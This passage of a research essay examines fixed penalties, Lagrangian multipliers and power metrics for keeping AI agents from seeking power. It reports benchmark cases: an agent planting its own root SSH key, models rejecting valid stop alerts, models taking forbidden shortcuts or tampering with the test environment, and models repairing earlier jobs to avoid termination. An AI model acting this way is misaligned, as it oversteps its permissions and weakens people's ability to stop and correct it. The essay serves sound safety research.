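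Now suppose the penalty applies only to the excess of the average cost over the limit:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \kappa\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]-b,\ 0\big)$$

With κ = 3, the agent incurs no penalty until it takes power in more than 2% of episodes. Each case beyond that adds 2 to the reward but incurs a penalty of 3, so the agent stops at 2%. It would also stop there with κ = 20. This is called an exact penalty because a finite weight gives exactly the solution of the constrained problem.

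Developers could instead penalize each episode for its own excess, $\max(C-b, 0)$. With a weight of 3, taking power in an episode gains the agent 2 but incurs a penalty of 3 × 0.98 = 2.94, so the agent never takes power.

| What the fixed weight multiplies | Weight 1 | Weight 3 | Weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole cost | always takes power | never | never |
| The excess of the average over 0.02 | always | 2% of episodes | 2% of episodes |
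| Each episode's excess over 0.02 | always | never | never |

The lower two rows use the same limit and the same fixed weights. Yet at weight 3, one penalty allows 20,000 cases of power-taking in a million episodes and the other allows none. An adaptive multiplier on the average would also end at 20,000. So for rare acts of power acquisition, the choice of where to apply the penalty matters more than whether its weight changes.

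### Why a finite weight can be enough

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, brought exact penalties to PPO. Their proof is short. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy within the limit and $\lambda^*$ its multiplier. If κ is at least $\lambda^*$, then for any policy π

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \kappa\max\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]-b,0\big)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\lambda^*\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]-b\big)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R]$$

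The left inequality holds because the penalty on the excess is at least as large as the constraint term that the Lagrangian subtracts. The right one holds because $\pi^*$ maximizes the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$, and the constraint term is zero at $\pi^*$. Since $\pi^*$ incurs no penalty, it scores $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R]$, and no other policy can score higher.

The theorem allows κ to equal $\lambda^*$, but in the two-choice example κ has to be larger. At κ = $\lambda^*$ = 2, an agent that always takes power scores 3 − 2 × 0.98 = 1.04 after the penalty, the same as one that takes it in 2% of episodes.

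A more serious gap is the assumption that $\pi^*$ maximizes the Lagrangian. This is true when the agent can mix policies freely, but it can fail for the policies that one neural network can represent. It fails in the cosine problem, where a limit of 0.5 on sin $x$ gives a multiplier of about 0.58, but the weight on the excess has to be above 1.73 for the right answer to score best. The exact penalty still works where the plain weight failed, but a weight slightly above the multiplier would be too small. Ramirez and colleagues criticize only plain weights and explicitly exempt penalties on violations.

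The penalty also needs a sharp corner at the limit. If developers squared the excess, the agent would settle at $p = 0.02 + 1/\kappa$, which is 3% with a weight of 100 and 2.1% with a weight of 1,000. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, notes that smooth penalties typically become exact only as the weight goes to infinity.

Zhang and colleagues tested their fixed-penalty method on simulated robots, with five runs per task. In one task with a cost limit of 50, it earned a reward of 254 at a cost of 46, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 190 at a cost of 28. In another, with a limit of 0.5, it earned 4.57 at a cost of 0.51, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 3.49 at 0.48. The fixed penalty earned more reward partly by incurring more cost. That is good for a robot if any cost within the limit is acceptable, but less attractive if the cost measures stolen credentials.

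With real batches, the effective weight varies, because the penalty applies in full when a batch's mean is over the limit and not at all otherwise. With κ = 20, an agent in the two-choice example gains nothing from further power-taking once the penalty is on in roughly one batch out of ten, since the average weight is then 2. With batches of 512 episodes, the penalty is on that often when the agent takes power in a little over 1% of episodes. This switching adjusts the average weight as a multiplier would, but it doesn't depend on earlier batches.

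### The penalty in Certifiable Safe RLHF

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* applies this idea to a language model. It keeps most of Safe RLHF's training procedure but replaces the cost model and the multiplier. The researchers object that the multiplier needs tuning for individual prompts, that its updates destabilize training, and that the theory guarantees the constraint only on average across the policies produced during training.

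The complaint about prompts is puzzling, because Safe RLHF uses a single λ and adjusts it automatically. The point about averages is stronger. The agent in the two-choice example could switch between always and never taking power as λ crosses 2. It might take power 2% of the time on average over training, but developers would release only one of the policies, and averaging the parameters of large networks does not average their behavior.

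The fixed penalty replaces the moving multiplier with a constant weight of 20 on the amount by which the average cost exceeds the threshold. It sets no limit on the cost of individual responses, despite the word "certifiable". During training, the PPO update includes the cost term for the whole batch when the batch's mean cost is over the threshold, and omits it otherwise.

The threshold is unclear. The cost model gives scores between 0 and 1, but the training settings list the threshold as −0.4 or −0.5. If the minus sign follows Safe RLHF's notation, which writes the limit as −d, the limit on the average score is 0.4 or 0.5, and a model could give flagrantly unsafe answers to 40% of prompts without penalty. If the researchers instead put the negative number into their own formula, every batch exceeds the threshold and the penalty never switches off. It would then be a plain weight of 20,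 the kind of penalty that the exact-penalty theory was supposed to improve on.

The guarantee concerns the best possible policy under the penalty. If rewards have a maximum size $R_{\max}$ and

$$\lambda \ge \frac{R_{\max}}{\epsilon}$$

then this policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit, and its mean cost is at most ε over the limit. The argument is that a policy further over the limit would lose more than $R_{\max}$ and end up below zero, while a policy within the limit pays nothing. This step needs rewards that are never negative. If they can fall to $-R_{\max}$, the weight has to be twice as large.

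This proof doesn't need a multiplier or mixtures of policies, so it also covers neural networks, but its bound is much looser. In the two-choice example, where the highest reward is 3, a weight of 20 gives ε = 0.15 and guarantees only that the agent takes power in at most 17% of episodes, although the true optimum is 2%. If rewards went up to 10 and the limit were 0.5, the same weight would guarantee only a mean cost of at most 1, which is uninformative because 1 is the highest possible score. The researchers admit that they use a moderate weight and no information about $R_{\max}$. The theorem also assumes that training finds the global optimum, which PPO does not guarantee.

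The penalty does apply to single responses when the finished model is used. The model writes ten candidate answers, and a program picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting $\lambda\max(c-d,0)$ for that answer alone. If at least one candidate is within the limit and the weight $\lambda$ is large enough, the chosen answer exceeds the limit by at most ε. A human expert judged 76 of 80 answers chosen this way to be safe, compared with 49 of 80 when the candidates came from Safe RLHF. But for an agent with tools, choosing among ten finished episodes would come too late, since the agent would already have used the credentials. Developers would have to choose among proposed actions or run the candidates in a sandbox.

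### A new cost model and a fair comparison

Part of the improvement comes from the cost model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that Safe RLHF's comparisons can outweigh its safety labels, because five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels. A safe answer that is repeatedly judged less safe than others may then get a positive cost. The researchers instead fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 2,500 question-and-answer pairs, each labeled safe or unsafe. Many of the safe pairs contain alarming words, so that the model has to learn more than a list of keywords.

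They also trained this kind of classifier on Safe RLHF's own data and tested both cost models on 1,000 examples. The classifier correctly labeled 444 of 466 safe answers and 526 of 534 unsafe ones. Safe RLHF's cost model flagged all the unsafe answers, but also 422 of the safe ones. That is surprisingly bad, given that Ji and colleagues found its zero point roughly where it should be. The paper's examples show Safe RLHF's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, so converting them to that scale might explain some of the difference.

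To separate the effects of the two changes, the researchers trained models with every combination of cost model and training method. Human evaluators judged the models' answers to the researchers' own prompts and to JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 adversarial prompts.

| Cost model | Training method | Safe answers, own prompts | Safe answers, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% |
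| Safe RLHF | fixed penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| New classifier | adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% |
| New classifier | fixed penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% |

On JailbreakBench, the fixed penalty added 10.5 percentage points with the old cost model and 20.5 with the new, better one. There, 85.5% of the full method's answers were both safe and helpful, compared with 47.0% for Safe RLHF, so the gain did not come from refusing everything. This is the best evidence from a language model for using a fixed penalty instead of a moving multiplier.

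This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the weight, because the methods also differ in how strongly they penalize cost. In another trial, a weight that varied between 3 and 10 left many answers to jailbreak prompts unsafe, while a fixed weight of 30 brought every answer within the safe range but made many of them much less helpful. A fixed weight of 6 would have been a useful comparison.

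The result at 30 also fits the theory poorly. Once the weight on the excess is large enough, raising it further should not change the best policy. But helpfulness suffered, so the penalty was probably active in many batches where it should have been off in theory, because of either noise or the threshold. The researchers concede that the right weight depends on the task, and they list an adaptive but stable weight as future work.

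### A fixed penalty on power in text games

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a power cost. It used ten text games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark whose annotations score each scene for power, harm and unethical acts. The power scores are scaled so that an agent choosing at random gets 100.

They trained a separate agent for each game by Q-learning, a method that estimates how much future reward each available action will bring. Another version had an "artificial conscience", which the benchmark's creators had designed. A classifier scores every action for immorality, harm to others' well-being and power-seeking, and an action that crosses a threshold loses a fixed amount of its estimated value:

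$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(s,a) > \gamma\big]$$

Here $s$ is the scene, $a$ is the action, $f$ is the classifier's score and γ is the threshold. The penalty therefore applies to each action, even when the average is acceptable. The researchers also steered agents after training by mixing their action probabilities with those of new classifiers.

| Agent | Power (random = 100) | Game points |
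|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 11.98 |
| Trained for reward | 163.67 | 29.67 |
| Trained with the fixed penalty | 106.31 | 27.65 |
| Steered, classifier weight 0.2 | 103.1 | 19.2 |
| Steered, classifier weight 0.5 | 96.4 | 15.6 |
| Steered, classifier weight 1 | 87.9 | 11.9 |

Training for reward raised the power score by about 64 points over random play. The fixed penalty removed nine tenths of that rise and lost 7% of the game points. Steering at a weight of 0.2 gave a similar power score but lost a third of the game points. With full steering, the classifiers choose every action, and the agent did no better at the games than one playing at random. An agent that meets the penalty during training can look for other ways to score, which would explain why it lost far fewer game points than the agent steered at 0.2.

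These results are encouraging for a power cost, since the agents apparently didn't need most of the extra power to win points. They aren't evidence that fixed weights work better than adaptive ones, because Mujtaba and colleagues did not train an agent with a multiplier. The power penalty may not explain the whole fall in power, because the artificial conscience also penalized immoral and harmful actions. The steering scores for power are averages over agents that each targeted one kind of power, so the comparison between training and steering is rough.

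The results also varied widely between games. For the reward-trained agents, the money component of power averaged 151 with a standard deviation of 144, and its fall under steering was not statistically significant. The steering classifiers raised many false alarms. Their recall and F1 scores imply that only about 11% to 30% of the actions they flagged for power involved it, depending on the kind of power.

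The agents are very different from a language model under RLHF. Each agent trained on one game for 50,000 steps, was tested on that same game, and chose from a short list of actions that the game offered. A language model can write any command, works on many kinds of tasks, and learns from a reward model instead of a game score. The Q-learning agents also had no KL penalty keeping them near a cautious starting policy. When the researchers simply prompted a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to play, its power score was 101, but it earned only 12.84 points. Because it barely played better than chance, its result is weak evidence about whether competence at a task brings power with it.

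### Choosing the weight in advance

The main objection to a fixed penalty is that nobody knows the right weight before training. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 fixed weights, spanning six orders of magnitude, on a small classification task with a target of 70%. None hit the target, but 15 of the same 20 values worked as step sizes for a multiplier. In another example, finding a weight that made a network half as dense took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can need just one. Seven training runs would be very expensive for a large language-model agent.

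With the KL penalty, the rate of taking power changes less abruptly as a plain weight varies than it does in the table of the two-choice example, but it is still very sensitive to the weight. In the earlier calculation with this penalty, the agent took power in the desired 2% of episodes at a weight of 1.93. A weight of 1.5 would give about 60%, and 2.5 would give 0.007%. If the weight stays at 1.93 and the agent learns to use stolen access better, so that taking power earns 4 instead of 3, it will take power in more than 99% of episodes. An adaptive multiplier would rise to 2.93 and bring the rate back to 2%, if it adjusted quickly enough.

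Defenders of a fixed penalty on the excess can answer that the weight only has to be large enough, so a single weight of 20 would handle both cases. But the weight can't be arbitrarily large. Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst-case error from updating a policy on data from the previous one grows in proportion to the weight, and *CSPO* warns of noisier gradients and excessive caution. Zhang and colleagues suggest either raising the weight step by step during training, which makes the penalty much less fixed, or rescaling rewards and costs so that one weight suits many tasks.

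Another possibility is to calculate the weight. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* shows that when the reward model, cost model and reference policy are all fixed, the search over policies reduces to a search for one number. With a KL penalty, the multiplier is the λ ≥ 0 that minimizes

$$\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{(R-\lambda C)/\beta}\Big] + \lambda b$$

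In the two-choice example, this gives the same 1.93. Developers could estimate the expectation from the reference policy's episodes without training anything, but this might not work for power. If the reference policy takes power once in 100,000 episodes, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain no case of it, and the calculated weight will then be zero. Even a larger sample may miss the most profitable ways to take power, which the agent discovers only during training.

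Developers who want no power-taking at all can more simply clip the reward to a fixed range, say 0 to 10, and subtract more than 10 for every unit of excess power in an episode. Any episode with a full unit of excess then has a negative net reward, however capable the agent becomes, and nobody has to estimate a multiplier. This seems the best use of a fixed penalty, but it makes false alarms more harmful. Suppose an honest method earns a reward of 3, and the cost model wrongly assigns it one unit of excess in a quarter of episodes. Even at a weight of 10, its average net reward is only 0.5, so the agent will prefer a clumsier method that earns 1 and never triggers a false alarm.

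Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints help accountability, because the finished model can be checked against a stated limit, whereas lowering a weight relaxes the requirement and can look like routine tuning. This argument applies to a plain weight on power, but a penalty on power above a limit still states that limit, so an auditor can check it in the same way. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may suit a proxy with no clear threshold better than a constraint does. Excess power may well be such a proxy, unless annotators can agree on how much access a task needs.

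## Whether power can be scored well enough to constrain

Suppose a company asks an agent to set up a server so that people can log in only with a cryptographic key. The agent needs root access, meaning full control of the machine, to change the login settings. It changes them correctly, then adds its own key to the list of keys that can log in as root, so it can return at any time. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) use a nearly identical case in *SysAdmin* as an example of power-seeking.

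An average limit, a tail limit and a fixed penalty would all require a power score for that spare key. That score differs greatly across four published definitions of power.

### Four scores for one spare key

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, the paper whose theorems Thorstad criticizes, treat power as the ability to achieve many different goals. They draw a goal at random, as a reward for every state of the world, and ask how well the best policy for that goal could do from the agent's present state. The average over goals is the agent's power:

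$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can get from state $s$ under goal $R$, with later rewards discounted by γ. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front keeps the value finite as γ approaches 1.

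Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can move to any of $k$ states and stay there gets the best of $k$ draws, so its power is $k/(k+1)$. If our agent can't get back into the server after the job, its power is 0.5. If the spare key lets it bring about 99 different outcomes, its power is 0.99. A key to every machine in the company might allow 9,999 outcomes, but that would raise its power only to 0.9999. This is a poor scale for a cost that should most discourage the largest acquisitions of power.

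How much a key for logging back in changes an agent's measured power also depends on when power is measured. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step, their power differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. While the agent is logged in as root, it can add or delete the key in one step, so with γ = 0.99 the key changes its power by at most 0.01. The large difference appears only after the session ends, when an agent without a key can't get back in.

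The score also depends on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to reach the shutdown state, that state has the most power. A high score also isn't necessarily bad. Thorstad notes that an agent better able to achieve its goals may have the goal of benefiting humanity. An agent that saves a copy of the old login settings before changing them also gains options, and administrators would want it to do this.

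Nobody can compute the best policy for every goal on a real server. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate a related quantity from text records of an agent's behavior. Empowerment is how much information an agent's actions carry about later states. Their method trains networks to distinguish the observation that actually came later from observations in other runs, with and without knowing the agent's action. The improvement from knowing the action estimates its influence. In small games where the researchers could calculate the true values, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with them. But empowerment also rose with task performance, and Song and colleagues propose it as a measure of general capability, so penalizing it would penalize competence.

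The text games that Mujtaba and colleagues used have a more concrete definition. It adds up four kinds of power over all the scenes in a playthrough $\tau_i$, then averages over $k$ playthroughs:

$$\mathrm{Power}(\pi)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(E_{\text{physical}}+E_{\text{money}}+E_{\text{well-being}}+E_{\text{social}}\big)(\tau_i)$$

The well-being term measures influence over other characters' well-being, and the social term measures effects on anyone's social status. The spare key uses no physical energy, earns no money and changes nobody's status, so it would score about zero until the agent used it. Privileges and persistence, the kinds of power most relevant to a server, have no term of their own.

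*SysAdmin* instead compares what the agent acquires with the minimum the task requires. Azarm and colleagues state the rule in words, but as a cost it could be

$$C_P=\sum_{g\,\in\,G\setminus M} w(g)$$

where $G$ is everything the agent gained, $M$ is the minimum necessary, and $w(g)$ is a weight for severity. Root access during the job is in $M$ and costs nothing. The spare key is outside $M$, so it has a positive cost from the moment the agent adds it.

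Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMCP*, define power as the set $\Phi(s)$ of actions that an agent can use in state $s$. Several of them also worked on Safe RLHF, but here they don't train the agent on a cost. A separate model on the server that supplies the agent's tools predicts what each tool could lead to, and removes the dangerous ones. Ideally, it leaves

$$\Phi^*(s)=\{a\in\mathcal A \mid P(s'\in\mathcal S_{\text{unsafe}}\mid s,a)=0\}$$

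The unsafe states are catastrophic failures and states from which every action leads to one. Adding a key instead puts the server in what Wang and colleagues call a critical state, where nothing has gone wrong but some action could cause a failure. The formula therefore allows the key and rules out only its harmful uses, unless developers count lasting root access as a failure in itself. Turning $\Phi(s)$ into a cost by counting tools wouldn't work well either, because a tool that can run any command would count the same as a calculator.

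| Definition of power | Score for the spare key | Where zero lies |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to reach many goals (Turner and colleagues) | Small during the session, large afterwards | No useful zero; an agent stuck in one state scores 0.5 in the example |
| Sum of four kinds of power (Mujtaba and colleagues) | About zero until the agent uses the key | No power in any scene; the published scores set random play to 100 |
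| Access beyond the minimum (Azarm and colleagues) | Positive at once | Exactly what the task needs |
| Set of usable actions (Wang and colleagues) | A larger set, but no number | None |

Access beyond the minimum looks like the best of these measures for a constraint. Annotators can judge whether it is zero, and that judgment matches the safe/unsafe labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF.

### Removing tools instead of scoring them

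SafeMCP is still the closest of these systems to a working limit on a language model's power. The SafeMCP paper introduces PowerSeeking Bench, a set of 112 prompts that tempt an agent to gain power and then misuse it. The system prompts put efficiency above safety, and the tasks contain obstacles such as a denied permission. The 80 simulated tools include ones for logging in as an administrator, renting processors and creating a hidden user account.

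With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, SafeMCP raised the share of safe runs from 37% to 92% and the share that produced the expected useful result from 17% to 35%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, safety rose from 50% to 88% and usefulness from 13% to 19%. A general content filter reached 100% safety with both models, but usefulness was only 5% with GPT-4o-mini and 0% with Llama because the filter stopped almost everything. Removing a dangerous tool instead lets the agent look for another way to finish.

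SafeMCP did not increase usefulness on every test. On ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with hidden risks, it made Claude 3.5 Sonnet safer (from 63% to 94%) but less useful (from 54% to 42%). SafeMCP had learned from simulated environments that used ToolEmu's tools. On a benchmark outside its training data, it raised GPT-4o's average safety score from 31.2% to 77.6%, but many failures remained.

A filter needs no multiplier and has no budget that allows an agent to commit rare violations. But it leaves the agent's inclinations unchanged, so the agent may take a spare key on any server without the filter.

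### The baseline for legitimate access

Researchers who study AI side effects have long argued about which baseline to measure an agent's effects against. The simplest is the state of the world when the agent started, but *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) points out that this may penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause. For example, if a manager gives our agent an extra role halfway through the job, it would be penalized unless it gave the role up.

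Another choice of baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) warns that a poor baseline can encourage "offsetting", in which an agent undoes its own work to cancel the penalty. Suppose the company asks for an account that the agent will use for nightly backups. Without the agent, no such account would exist, so the agent could lower its cost by deleting the account after collecting the reward.

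*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes the stepwise inaction baseline, a remedy for offsetting that compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Doing nothing therefore always has zero cost. This would be a serious flaw in a power cost, because an agent can keep a login after a job by doing nothing. If the job required the login, the agent would never incur a cost for it.

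Scheduled jobs create a related gap. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* notes that the agent avoids the penalty for effects that would also happen if it did nothing. If the agent schedules a script to install its key at midnight, the key appears even if the agent does nothing then. The cost function would have to penalize the script when the agent schedules it.

None of these baselines includes what the task needs. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FORTIS*, define that formally for agents that choose among "skills", which are packaged instructions for a type of task. Each skill has a privilege level $\ell$ from 0, for only looking at things, to 4, for administrative or bulk control. The right skill for a request $q$ is the one with the lowest level among those that can fulfil it:

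$$s^\star(q)=\arg\min_{s\in\Gamma(q)}\ell(s)$$

The researchers tested ten models on email, online shopping and file management without showing them the privilege levels or telling them to use as little privilege as possible. The models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of 600 requests, mostly by choosing a skill with too much privilege. In a second test, each model received a skill and chose tools for 1,543 requests. It went beyond the minimum set of tools in 44% to 61% of cases, depending on the model.

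Azarm and colleagues, by contrast, found power-seeking in about 2% of tasks. The tasks and models differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the baseline. In the tool test, Li and colleagues count any tool outside the minimum set, even a harmless one. Azarm and colleagues tuned their judge to ignore unnecessary administrator commands if using them is standard practice. An agent that opens a full root session to edit one file would break a strict least-privilege rule but probably pass in *SysAdmin*. A 2% limit on the power cost would therefore be very demanding under Li and colleagues' baseline but barely restrict an agent under Azarm and colleagues' baseline.

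### Temporary access and blame for early steps

Developers also have to decide whether the cost should measure the power an agent holds at the end of a task or the power it gains along the way. Suppose an agent takes unnecessary root access at step 12 of a 40-step job and gives it up at step 30. A cost based on the final state would be zero, even if the agent had copied the customer database while it had access.

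Adding one unit of cost every time the agent takes access would catch this, but it would also encourage hoarding. An agent that took root access twice and gave it up in between would incur two units, while one that took it once and kept it would incur one. Adding cost for each step of excess access avoids this, since the agent would incur cost for 18 steps if it gave up root at step 30 and for 28 if it kept it to the end. The key left behind needs an additional cost because it outlasts the episode.

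The learning algorithm then has to connect the cost to the right action. Safe RLHF puts the whole cost on the last token. If the signal weakens by 5% with every step back, a cost at step 40 reaches step 12 at 24% of its strength, and all the innocent steps in between receive more blame. A better way is to write the final excess $P_T$ as a sum of changes:

$$P_T-P_0=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(P_t-P_{t-1}\big)$$

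Assigning a cost to each change in the agent's access when it happens leaves the episode's total cost unchanged, so the limit still means the same thing, but the cost of a spare key now falls on the step that added it. This requires measuring the agent's access after every step. A program can do that by reading lists of keys, roles and scheduled jobs, but a network that needs the whole transcript can't give a reliable score halfway through.

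If the job required root access, the agent did nothing wrong by acquiring it at step 12. Its mistake was failing to give it up at step 40. Penalizing step 12 would teach the agent to avoid access it needs, so training should apply the penalty at the end of the job, as Safe RLHF already does.

Where no program can read the agent's access, Song and colleagues' estimates might help annotators choose which actions to check, because actions with high empowerment often marked turning points in a run. Wang and colleagues also train SafeMCP's own model with two separate rewards instead of a single grade at the end. The model receives one right after its verdict on whether the next state is safe, and the other after its list of tools to remove.

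### The AI's power or people's loss of it

The danger of an AI gaining power is mostly that people lose control, so developers could measure that loss directly. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define the power of a person $h$ as

$$W_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

where $V_h(s,g)$ is the probability that the person could reach goal $g$, given what they know and how others are likely to behave. Someone who can freely choose among eight certain outcomes has a power of 3 bits. Setting ζ above 1 favors reliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth nothing. Zero bits is also the power of a person with only one certain outcome.

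After our agent adds its key, the human administrators can still do everything they could before. Their power falls only if the model predicts that the agent will use the key against them. If the agent instead deletes their keys and leaves them able to reach only one of eight possible outcomes, their power drops from 3 bits to zero. A cost function based on this loss would detect lockouts well but could miss an agent quietly accumulating power until it was too late. It would also penalize an agent for following an instruction to remove a former employee's access, so it needs a baseline that accounts for legitimate changes.

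Heitzig and Potham combine people's power into a measure that gives the most weight to those who have little. With one of their suggested settings, losing one of two options a person can be certain of counts 50 times as much as losing 50 of 100. They intend the measure to be the agent's main objective, pursued only softly, rather than a side constraint. Computing it requires a model of the world that includes people's possible goals, habits and beliefs about one another. Building that model is a lot of work just to score a key on a server, but the approach might be better for scoring influence, which doesn't appear in a list of permissions.

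Neither measure covers an AI that helps a person seize power, because an agent could help with a coup without gaining any access for itself. That kind of help belongs in the harm cost, or in a third cost with its own limit. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how much models help users who want to shift power, and whether this depends on who asks, the language of the request, and whom it affects.

### What happened in two sets of sandbox tests

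For *SysAdmin*, Azarm and colleagues gave seven models administrative jobs on an isolated Linux machine. Each run consisted of ten jobs in one conversation, with up to 25 turns per job. The system prompt contained a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, a notice that reviewers would look for shortcuts, both, or neither. Each model had ten runs in each of these four conditions, for a total of 2,800 jobs.

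In the main runs, a language-model judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82%, as power-seeking. Human annotators agreed with 40 of the flags and rejected 11. After the researchers corrected for the judge's errors, the rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate positive control of 40 runs, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power, and the judge flagged every run.

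The corrected rates assume that the judge missed nothing in the 2,749 tasks it didn't flag. The annotators first checked 51 of these and found no power-seeking. That sample alone is compatible with a miss rate of up to 5.7%, or about 157 tasks, nearly four times the number of confirmed cases. They then checked more and still found none, so the true number of misses is probably much lower, but these checks can't show that it is zero.

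Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for nearly half the flags, but many of its cases may not have been about power. It often finished a job and then started the next one in the queue, guessing from the name what that job involved. Azarm and colleagues attributed much of this behavior to hallucination but still counted it.

The researchers also left refusals to stop out of the power-seeking rate and scored them separately, although their definition of power-seeking includes evading oversight and resisting termination. During some jobs, they sent the agent a security alert, with a valid code, telling it to stop. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the alerts, usually as suspected attempts to trick it, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs. If the refusals were included, Opus 4.6 would go from a corrected rate of about 1% to seeking power in most of the runs where it received an alert.

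In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) used programs instead of a judge to detect violations. They built seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can scale down services and request an extension, or move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Ten models did each task in eight variants, three times per variant, for 1,680 runs in total.

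The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The variants help explain why models take shortcuts:

| Change to the task | Compared with | Change in shortcut rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Official procedure blocked | Baseline | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | Baseline | +6.2 |
| Policy vague | Baseline | +4.8 |
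| Success described as critical | Baseline | 0.0 |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | Permitted, useful shortcut | −7.6 |

When a permitted shortcut no longer helped, the models almost stopped using it. This supports the basic argument for a power cost, because it suggests that agents take extra access when it helps them finish the job. It also suggests that obstacles would elicit violations during training better than dramatic prompts would.

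The programs were more reliable than the judge in *SysAdmin*, but they still made mistakes. Other language models later audited the 84 runs the programs flagged and supported 81 of those flags, while annotators upheld 78% of the judge's flags. Two of the programs' doubtful flags seem to have come from commands that only read a file but contained a word associated with writing. The researchers also added two violations by hand in runs where the agent had tampered with the test environment.

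The low rates in both benchmarks come from short tasks and from models that newer ones have surpassed. In *SysAdmin*, the rate was 8.7% for tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% for tasks that took five or fewer. Low rates in ordinary office tasks are also weak evidence of how agents behave in other settings, as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face illustrates.

### What annotators would have to label

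These results suggest that developers could get usable labels for some kinds of power if they build the tasks themselves. At the rate of violations that the *SysAdmin* annotators confirmed, finding 1,000 would take about 70,000 tasks. Planting shortcuts in the tasks makes violations much cheaper to find. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues estimate that repeating their experiment would cost around $300, or about $3.50 per violation. But 1,000 violations from the same seven tasks would mostly teach a cost model to recognize those seven shortcuts, so the main expense would be designing new tasks.

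Developers could also write violations into existing transcripts. To train SafeMCP, Wang and colleagues took harmless simulated runs, found the points where an agent could have gone wrong, and changed what followed so that the agent gained power. Each original and its altered version form a matched pair, which suits a cost model that learns from comparisons. The invented violations may differ from those that an agent discovers during training.

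Rare violations also make agreement between raters look better than it is. Wang and colleagues compared human and GPT-4o safety labels on 144 ToolEmu cases and found 97.92% agreement, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.657. If the labels were yes or no, these figures imply that both raters called three cases unsafe and disagreed about three others. Measuring agreement separately on suspected violations would reveal disagreements that the many harmless cases obscure.

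Some of those disputes are about what power-seeking is. When threatened with termination, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes went back to repair earlier jobs to keep its pass rate above 70%, and openly gave that as its reason. The judge classified one such case as serious self-preservation, but an employer might call it diligence. Mujtaba and colleagues trained their classifiers only on examples where annotators had reached a consensus. This makes the data cleaner but removes the borderline cases needed to place a cost model's zero accurately.

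The minimum-access rule has a flaw when a task can't succeed without extra power. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official procedure, the forbidden shortcut became the only way to finish. Read literally, "what the task needs" would then include the shortcut, so taking it would add nothing to the power cost. The baseline should instead be what the agent has permission to use. An agent without enough permission should stop and report the problem, as GPT-5.5 did when the cloud credits ran short. The published rates also imply that about 18 of the 86 shortcuts were in variants that permitted them, and a power cost shouldn't count those.

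Each training task would therefore need a written list of permitted access, including what the agent must give up at the end. Annotators would then only have to decide whether the agent took or kept anything outside the list. For keys, roles, accounts and scheduled jobs, a program could often decide this by comparing the machine before and after the task, leaving annotators to grade only severity. Even a small error rate matters, however. The *SysAdmin* judge wrongly flagged 11 of about 2,760 innocent tasks, or 0.4%, so a yes-or-no cost based on it could not verify a limit of 0.1%.

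Ways of gaining influence are much harder to list. A message that persuades a manager to extend the agent's contract may look like an ordinary progress report, and the effect may appear weeks after the episode ends. Developers would have to rely on a score learned from few clear examples, so a strict numerical limit on influence would mean little for now.

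## Whether the multiplier settles

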